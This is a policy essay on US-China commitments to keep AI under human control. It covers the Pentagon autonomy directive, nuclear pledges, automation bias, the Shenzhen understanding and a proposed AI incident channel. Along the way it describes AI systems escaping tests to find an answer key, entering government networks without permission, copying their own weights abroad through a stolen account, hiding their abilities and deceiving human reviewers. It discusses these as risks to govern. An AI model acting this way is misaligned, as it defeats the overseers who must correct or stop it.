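| Survives speed? | Review period cut from 90 days to 30 | Untested, beside an instruction to adopt AI faster | No limit on pace and no duty to stop |

The administration narrowed the problem of controlling AI largely to hacking and left the rest to the companies. The shorter review is evidence of displacement only if fear of a rival caused it, but Sacks's reported objections could equally have come from a general dislike of regulation, which Trump expresses in the order's opening paragraph.

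The suspension of Anthropic's model over its cyber capabilities shows that officials will sacrifice speed when they think the threat is serious enough. No comparable order is publicly known against a company whose model had acted without permission, although three of the accord's signatories had reported such behavior by the time they met Trump.

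## From human control of AI to a human in military decisions

At the White House on 24 September 2026, the Chinese president Xi Jinping called for the development of AI to be "always under human control". On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Xi and President Trump had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent's statement covers far less than Xi's. Officials have used such phrases in several senses since 2012, and whether the Shenzhen understanding has much to do with losing control of AI depends on which sense is meant.

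### Three meanings of human control

Human control can mean that a person takes part in a decision to use a weapon, a requirement often called a human in the loop. It can also mean that operators can correct or stop an AI system after deploying it, or that society, through its laws and institutions, can decide how far and how fast AI develops. Loss of control means that operators can no longer correct or stop a system. It becomes more likely if society has no say over which systems companies build.

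Suppose an army uses an AI system to recommend targets. The system labels a lorry as a rocket launcher with 94 percent confidence. An officer looks at the image, agrees and orders the strike, so a human has made the decision. But in training the system learned to associate launchers with a type of radio mast that some ambulances also carry, and neither the army nor the company that built the system can detect this. The officer cannot correct the error because it looks like a right answer, and the operators have no reason to switch the system off. The company is also training a more capable successor, and no law allows anyone outside the company to delay it.

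The officer would be an even weaker safeguard if the system had aims its makers did not intend, because it could influence the officer's decisions by choosing which targets to show.

People can also keep control of a weapon without approving each shot. Some warships carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, but engineers have tested these guns for decades and the crew can turn them off.

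Military writers also use "loss of control" in a narrower sense. CNAS (2021) proposed seven principles for using autonomous weapons in war, partly to reduce the chance of "loss of control of the system or unintended engagements". The worry is that a weapon will attack something its commanders did not choose. That could be a disaster, but it is a different problem from an AI system that escapes a laboratory and resists attempts to stop it.

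### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop, and its glossary does not define "appropriate". The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), contains the same sentence, except with "shall be designed" instead of "will be designed".

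Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, but American officials had kept the phrase on purpose. CNAS (2023) describes it as central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and says that changing it would have been very significant. The United States argues that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon. For example, a captain who switches on a missile defence gun exercises judgment about when and where to use it, even though the gun then selects its own targets.

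The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without further intervention once someone activates them. Three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

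The less famous parts of the directive are closer to concern about loss of control because they deal with the power to correct and stop weapons. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off, and engineers must be able to reprogram a system quickly when it does something unintended. The department's "governable" principle also requires that people be able to deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. These rules apply to the Pentagon's own weapons.

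Their scope is narrow, though. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it would not apply to an AI agent that breaks into computer networks. Software that only advises a planning staff arguably falls outside it too. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the government has no policy on autonomous weapons in policing or border control. The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing their risk "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This resembles the Cold War rule of "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", under which bombs with known faults stayed on alert.

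### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The vagueness of the directive mattered in a dispute in early 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February to drop the two restrictions, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

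Dario Amodei argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, not that such weapons would always be wrong. A rule about who fires a weapon does not address whether people can depend on the AI. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces may act within the law. The second point has some force, since elected governments normally set military policy.

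But the law restricted autonomous weapons much less than Anthropic wanted, because the directive allows them after a review. OpenAI accepted a contract that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. If the policy requires only "appropriate" judgment, the contract is no clearer than the policy.

The dispute is some evidence that officials will not let safeguards on AI weapons limit their freedom of action, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted to remove a human from any particular decision. Hegseth objected to a company's veto, and he might have objected just as strongly if he had agreed with the company's restriction.

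### Decisions to use nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the easiest place to agree on a human in the loop, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise from the final order to the warnings and assessments that reach the president beforehand.

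Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle in Lima on 16 November 2024, the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both the White House and China's official summary of the meeting reported this. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that it was the first such agreement between the two countries and followed months of Chinese reluctance to discuss nuclear arms at all. The wording covers the decision but not the information behind it, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had mistaken a satellite for a missile would still fully comply.

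The UN General Assembly went further in late 2025 with a nonbinding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed countries to keep those systems under human control and oversight. This covers more than the final decision to launch, since the systems also include the networks that carry warnings and orders. The United States and Russia, which have the most warheads, voted against the resolution. Nuclear powers often oppose resolutions in which other states tell them how to run their arsenals, so the votes do not show that either country wants AI to launch missiles.

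Chinese analysts hoped in May 2026 that Trump and Xi would build on the Lima statement. The South China Morning Post reported calls for the two to discuss military AI when they met that month, after armed forces had used it in the US-Israeli war on Iran. By then the question of keeping a human in military decisions concerned conventional warfare as well as nuclear weapons.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

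Xi's September statement was about AI in general. According to ABC News, he said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control and serves the well-being of the people". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts this with a post in which Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he opposed guardrails.

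Xi had explained the phrase more fully in July, in a speech published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. These measures would give society some power over AI and could help operators stop a dangerous system.

The phrase's breadth is also a weakness. Xi did not describe a system that resists correction or propose a limit on building one. In the same speech he used "secure and controllable", an old phrase in Chinese technology policy that has often meant not depending on foreign suppliers. A government can support human control, so broadly defined, because it wants the state to control companies and their users. Xi may be concerned about losing control of AI, but his wording does not prove it.

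American officials also used broad language before the Shenzhen meeting. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release could help operators keep control of systems unrelated to weapons.

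Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent described the result on the television channel CNBC, in an interview reported by Reuters and carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called it one of the major achievements of the trip, but he described the rule in three different ways:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (by SI, he meant AI);
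- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These are different rules. If a general orders an attack on an island and 5,000 drones then choose their own targets there, the general has kept to the last version, because a human was involved in launching the operation. Under the version about any military decision, each drone's choice of target would arguably need a person too. The middle version depends on whether an action inside a larger operation counts as "major", a word Bessent did not explain.

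Neither government is publicly known to have released a written text. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account in English, does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The only agreement it reports between the two sides is an action plan for a stable relationship.

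Xinhua's longer report in Chinese, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), contains the same sentence about human control and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence. It does not mention a rule for the armed forces either. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hold back innovation.

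Bessent may be describing a real understanding despite China's silence, since official Chinese summaries leave out a good deal and Beijing accepted similar wording about nuclear weapons in 2024. But the Lima statement appeared in both governments' accounts, whereas the only public description of the Shenzhen rule comes from an American official speaking from memory on television. If the two governments disagree about what they promised, they will have no agreed text to consult. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the rule will work.

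| Statement | Wording | What people are supposed to control |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The use of force, to an undefined degree |
| US nuclear posture review, 2022 | A human in the loop | Actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Human control and oversight | Nuclear command systems that include AI |
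| Xi, September 2026 | "always under human control" | The development of AI |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Humans "always be involved" | Any military decision, or only major ones |

### Does a human reviewer catch mistakes?

All the narrower rules assume that a person in the loop will notice when the machine is wrong, but psychologists have found that people often don't. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, or to stop looking for problems it hasn't reported.

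In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but missed certain events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of those events, and students with it to 59 percent. The instruments were accurate throughout, so students with the aid could have caught the events it missed by checking the instruments.

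Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than soldiers, but trained crews have made similar mistakes. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the plane's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew decided to fire without catching the error. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

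Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, did better in September 1983, when a satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. He reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the warning. He had information from outside the faulty system and knew enough to doubt its warning. The Patriot crew had a minute and relied mainly on the system's own classification.

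AI makes those conditions harder to provide because it can produce recommendations faster than people can check them. Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender marked as a militant in Gaza, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts had to verify every target independently.

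A simple calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the review. Suppose that a system recommends 1,000 targets and 10 percent are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors let through

1,000 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 20 wrong strikes.

Reviewers who catch only 10 percent let through 90. Both groups satisfy a rule that a human must be involved. If a careful check takes half an hour, the careful group needs 500 hours, while a group that spends 20 seconds on each target needs less than six. An army in a hurry has a strong reason to choose the quick review, and the rule as Bessent described it would allow that.

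Training seems to help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more. For military decision support and other high-risk uses, the Federation of American Scientists recommends further measures, including independent review, audit logs and tests of how people behave when they use a system. With these measures, a reviewer can be a real safeguard against ordinary errors.

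Even a good reviewer offers less protection against a system that deceives people. Petrov could check the satellite warning against ground radar because the radar was independent of the satellites. If a single AI system prepares the target list, summarises the evidence and answers the officer's questions, it can give consistent answers that are all wrong. The officer would need a separate source of information. They would also need a way to find out what the system is trying to do, and researchers do not yet have a reliable one.

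### A smaller problem or a first step?

The case that the Shenzhen understanding narrowed the concern rests mostly on wording. Xi spoke in September about the development of AI, and nine days before the Shenzhen meeting Bessent spoke about command of the technology and tests before release. The commitment he announced on 20 November concerned military decisions. Political leaders could now tell the public that AI is under human control while referring to a rule that did not apply to any of the incidents of summer 2026. In one of them, OpenAI's models broke out of a test while looking for an answer key. No officer was asked to approve an attack, so a rule requiring an officer's approval would have made no difference.

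The narrower rule may also appeal to security officials because it requires little of them, since most commanders already want to decide when a war starts. Slowing the development of a model that might give their country an advantage is much harder to accept, and Bessent did not suggest it. He said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

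Defenders of the agreement can reply that great powers rarely begin with the hardest problem. Analysts told ABC News in September that rivalry made substantial cooperation unlikely soon, but that modest steps could lead to deeper diplomacy. There is already some evidence for this, as the commitment seems to have grown in two years despite a change of US president. The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, while Bessent's version covers major military actions of any kind. A rule against autonomous military action would also help somewhat to prevent loss of control, because a system without authority over weapons has fewer opportunities to do great harm. And it would slow one form of gradual handover, in which generals delegate more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do.

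The rule is hard to check, which weakens the reply. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a person approved a strike, and an army could change a weapon from supervised to autonomous with a software update. Foreign inspectors who examined the software would learn military secrets. The two governments could make the promise somewhat more credible by defining "major", comparing their doctrines, and keeping records of human approval to show each other after an accident. They are not publicly known to have agreed to any of this. Some measures against loss of control would be easier to verify, such as tests of a model by outside evaluators or limits on data centre size.

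The commitment now covers more weapons, but it still concerns the people who use military AI and not the companies that build the most capable models. Extending it from bombers to drones would not address the risk of a model hiding its abilities during a test. To address that, the two governments would need to add rules about correcting and stopping AI systems. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent mentioned on 10 November is a better place to start than the rule he announced afterwards. That exchange belongs to separate talks, which also include a channel for reporting incidents.

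The understanding is a reasonable first step towards preventing an accidental war, but a weak first step towards keeping control of advanced AI, because most of the risk of losing control would remain even if compliance improved.

### The four questions

Xi's phrase "always under human control" could cover loss of control, although he did not describe that problem. Bessent's version covers only a person's part in military decisions, so it clearly applies familiar words to a smaller problem. The American directive is older but more useful here, because it at least requires that operators be able to switch a weapon off.

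Unlike export controls, the Shenzhen rule would bind both countries' own armed forces, but it would not bind OpenAI or any Chinese developer. No office, budget or inspection arrangement is publicly known to support it. The directive has the resources of a large department, including testers and reviewing officials, but their task is to prevent weapon failures.

Bessent said that competition with China would not affect the military rule, and this may be true as long as the rule puts neither military at much of a disadvantage. The rule would be harder to keep in a war where one side's autonomous weapons reacted faster than the other side's officers could. Because "major" is undefined, both governments could then delegate more decisions without admitting that they had broken their promise. Hegseth's reaction to Anthropic's limits suggests that a defence department may have little patience with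 outside restrictions even in calmer conditions.

None of this amounts to displacement, because neither government is known to have dropped a measure against loss of control in exchange for the military rule, and Xi repeated his broader appeal at the same meeting. The narrowing is most visible in the American account of what the two leaders agreed.

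## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Besides their understanding on human involvement in military decisions, the United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. An AI system that escapes its operators' control could do harm in both countries, so the two governments have a reason to cooperate even as they compete to build better systems. Their agreements so far mainly address the narrower danger that one country might mistake the other's AI accident for an attack.

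### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The talks ended with the Biden administration, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes their end mainly to how they were staffed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

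Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. If so, the talks grew out of a fear of misuse by hackers. The agreement came two months before the July breakout at OpenAI. Bessent tied the talks to competition, saying in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that they were possible because the United States was "in the lead".

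Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel that week. They met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both governments had promised to hold a separate session of the dialogue that month, but none is publicly known to have taken place.

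### Two versions of one agreement

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical September announcements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

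Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text kept the old term. The difference is harmless while the White House uses "SI" for AI in general. If American law later gave the term a narrower meaning, an official could argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and required no warning.

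China's account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, adds that the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and repeats Xi's call for human control. Neither announcement mentions a system that people cannot correct or stop, although "incident" is broad enough to cover such a case. The two governments promised to establish a channel but did not promise to use it.

### What the channel is for

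*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes the situation that most worries specialists on both sides: an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or starts a military cyber operation, and the country under attack has minutes to decide whether its rival ordered it. The system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under a hacker's control. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a dedicated military hotline for one government to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

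Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, notes that the 2022 US nuclear posture review, like the 2018 one, left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. An AI agent that accidentally entered military networks could therefore start a much larger crisis than its developer imagined if the intrusion were mistaken for a deliberate attack.

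Lonergan classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They would not slow AI development in either country, and they include no means of enforcement or verification.

The governments have not announced what counts as an incident. A model that breaks into a foreign ministry's computers would presumably qualify, but one that escapes and harms nobody might not. The two sides may also disagree about what makes an incident serious. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so Chinese officials might want warnings about political content that Americans would consider protected speech.

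*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it is also unclear who would staff the channel. China's foreign ministry has assigned AI to its arms control department, while in Washington several agencies handle AI and the Treasury has led the talks. The two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). An official who learned that an AI agent was inside a Chinese military network would need to know whether to use the AI channel or the military one.

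Even a well-staffed line can fail if one side does not answer. Chinese officials refused American calls over an existing military line in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says that Chinese officers avoid talking to Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. That delay could be too long for automated cyberattacks, which could escalate within minutes.

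The expected response to an alert is just as uncertain. The country that receives one might be expected to refrain from retaliating, to help find copies of the model, or only to acknowledge the message. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without a shared understanding of how to respond, a government could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

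### A model copies itself abroad

Suppose an American company is testing a new model. On 1 March the model copies its weights to servers in Singapore, which it rents through a stolen account. The company doesn't notice until 14 March, 13 days later, which is about as long as OpenAI took in July.

Until then, perhaps nobody knows. The hosting firm sees a customer running a large program. American intelligence agencies might notice unusual traffic but have no particular reason to watch that account. If the copy starts probing Chinese networks, Chinese security staff could discover it before its developer does.

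No federal law clearly requires the company to tell the federal government about the escape. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An escape without casualties would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company's lawyers could spend some time debating whether it had. If they decided the law applied and the company used the full 15 days, a California official would be the first official to hear of the escape, on 29 March, 28 days after it happened.

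The European Union might hear sooner, because its code of practice gives signatory companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. A Chinese developer might have only hours to inform its government under China's cybersecurity rules, if the authorities treated the escape as a network security incident. The Chinese government might therefore learn about accidents at home faster than the American government, though it would be no more obliged to share what it learned.

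Once the White House knew, it would have several reasons to keep quiet. A warning would reveal that American safeguards had failed and show what the model could do. If it included the location of the servers, Chinese intelligence could try to seize the weights of one of the most valuable models in the world. China might also demand compensation or inspections. If the company supplied the Pentagon, officials might classify the episode.

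A rough illustration shows when a warning would be worthwhile. Suppose that disclosure costs the United States 5, and that a crisis in which China mistakes the escape for an attack would cost 200. Let *q* be the chance of that mistake if Washington says nothing, and assume that a warning would prevent it. The warning pays if

200*q* > 5,

which means that *q* must be above 2.5 percent. If the copy is attacking a Chinese electricity company, *q* may well be higher than that. If it is sitting quietly in Singapore, *q* is close to zero and silence looks better, although people have lost control of the same model in both cases. A channel that depends on fear of war will mostly carry news of accidents that look like attacks.

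Something close to this happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia was unlikely to suspect an attack, but China might have suspected one if the model had entered a Chinese system.

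### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to transmit, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. The link, nicknamed the "red telephone", was a pair of teleprinter connections, one by cable and one by radio. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages around the clock. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that US aircraft were heading towards the ship only to investigate.

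The hotline gave leaders a way to talk but did not oblige them to. The United States and the Soviet Union added duties on 30 September 1971, in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each side had to notify the other immediately in two situations, if they could create a risk of nuclear war:

- an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation;
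- the appearance of unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems.

Each side also had to announce in advance any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. For urgent messages, they would mainly use the hotline.

The agreement also treated a country's own weapons as part of the danger. Each government promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to try to disarm or destroy a weapon involved in an accident before it caused damage. But each side could decide which improvements its safeguards needed, so American officials could keep older bombs on alert without breaking the agreement.

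| | Accidents agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What calls for a warning | Specific nuclear events that could lead to war | "Incidents", without a public definition |
| Who has the facts | The armed forces | Mostly private companies |
| Duty to warn | Immediate | None announced |
| Duty to prevent accidents at home | Maintain safeguards and try to disarm the weapon | None announced |

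The Cold War duties were workable because governments owned the weapons and kept track of them. A detonation or missile launch was a definite event that the other side had a fair chance of detecting with radar, satellites or seismic instruments, so hiding one was risky. A warning gave away little, since it did not reveal how to build the weapon. Both governments also knew that a misunderstanding could destroy them within hours.

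Most of these conditions don't hold for AI. The US government doesn't own the leading models and may not know what the models are doing. Al-Sayed points out that some of the hacking incidents of 2026 became known only because companies reported themselves. A model's escape can also look like an ordinary intrusion, and unlike a lost bomb, a copied model can keep spreading after the warning.

Al-Sayed examines a later model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to establish in 1987. The centers' staff send each other notifications under arms control agreements 24 hours a day, using short, standard forms. She thinks designing similar forms for AI could push governments to work out the technical and organisational details of wider rules. But she considers such a channel pointless unless states also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable.

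The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 supports her argument. The 1971 agreement covered weapons but not power stations, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify one another of reactor accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The convention is a closer precedent for AI than the hotline because it covers civilian accidents. But it works best where operators already have to report to a national regulator. Other countries can also detect radiation when a government keeps quiet about an accident, whereas an escaped model might leave no comparable trace.

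### Shared danger or managed competition?

Bessent has made the best public case that the two governments see a shared danger. In his speech of 10 November, he foresaw an exchange of testing methods. This would do more than a hotline to prevent loss of control, because developers could use the methods to find a dangerous model before it escaped. He also said in the speech that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

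BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, but he did not define the guardrails. They could be a ban on AI that improves itself, the rule about military decisions, or only the channel the two leaders had already approved. China's account does not support a larger agreement, since it describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

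Trump's other remarks point towards competition. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI but acknowledged that it had harmful elements needing careful management. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that in September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is unusually direct evidence for displacement, since a president gave competition as his reason for resisting safeguards. It isn't proof, because he was declining to add safeguards rather than withdrawing existing ones, and he approved the incident channel the same week.

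On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the restrictions threaten the improvement in relations. By Bessent's reasoning in May, however, the restrictions suit the talks, because he thought the United States could safely talk while it was ahead. China has the opposite incentive, and argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. It regards many American controls as attempts to preserve US dominance.

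The talks could also directly help the United States compete with China. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may help win support for the dialogue in Congress, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a good reason to reveal little. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing technical information that exposes no sensitive details, which seems the most realistic approach.

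Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs may take up much of their time because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government appears to have announced an AI agreement for them to sign. They could define what counts as an incident, or name the offices responsible for the channel, without slowing either country's research, so it would be hard to blame a delay in even these steps on reluctance to slow research.

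### The four questions

Neither government named loss of control in the September announcements. Xi's appeal for human control and Bessent's remarks about testing come closer to the subject than the agreed text does. In that text, "incident" could include an escaped model, or it could mean only an attack on a military network.

No known measure restricts either country's own AI systems. The channel does not require companies to report incidents to their governments, and nothing made public requires the governments to report them to each other. Neither government has announced a budget or staff for the channel. Senior officials have spent time on the subject, but they also did so for the Geneva talks of 2024, which did not last.

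The dialogue has survived competition so far. Both leaders continued to endorse cooperation on AI after the new chip restrictions. That was an easy test because nothing in the dialogue slows anyone's AI development. The dialogue would face a harder test if American evaluators found a serious fault in a leading model and had to decide whether to tell China.

For now, the two governments are focusing only on the part of the shared danger of losing control of AI that could start a war between them. A working channel might prevent a catastrophe. But to absorb the wider concern about losing control, they would also have to learn about failures inside their own companies and treat an AI's escape as serious even if the other side would never notice it.
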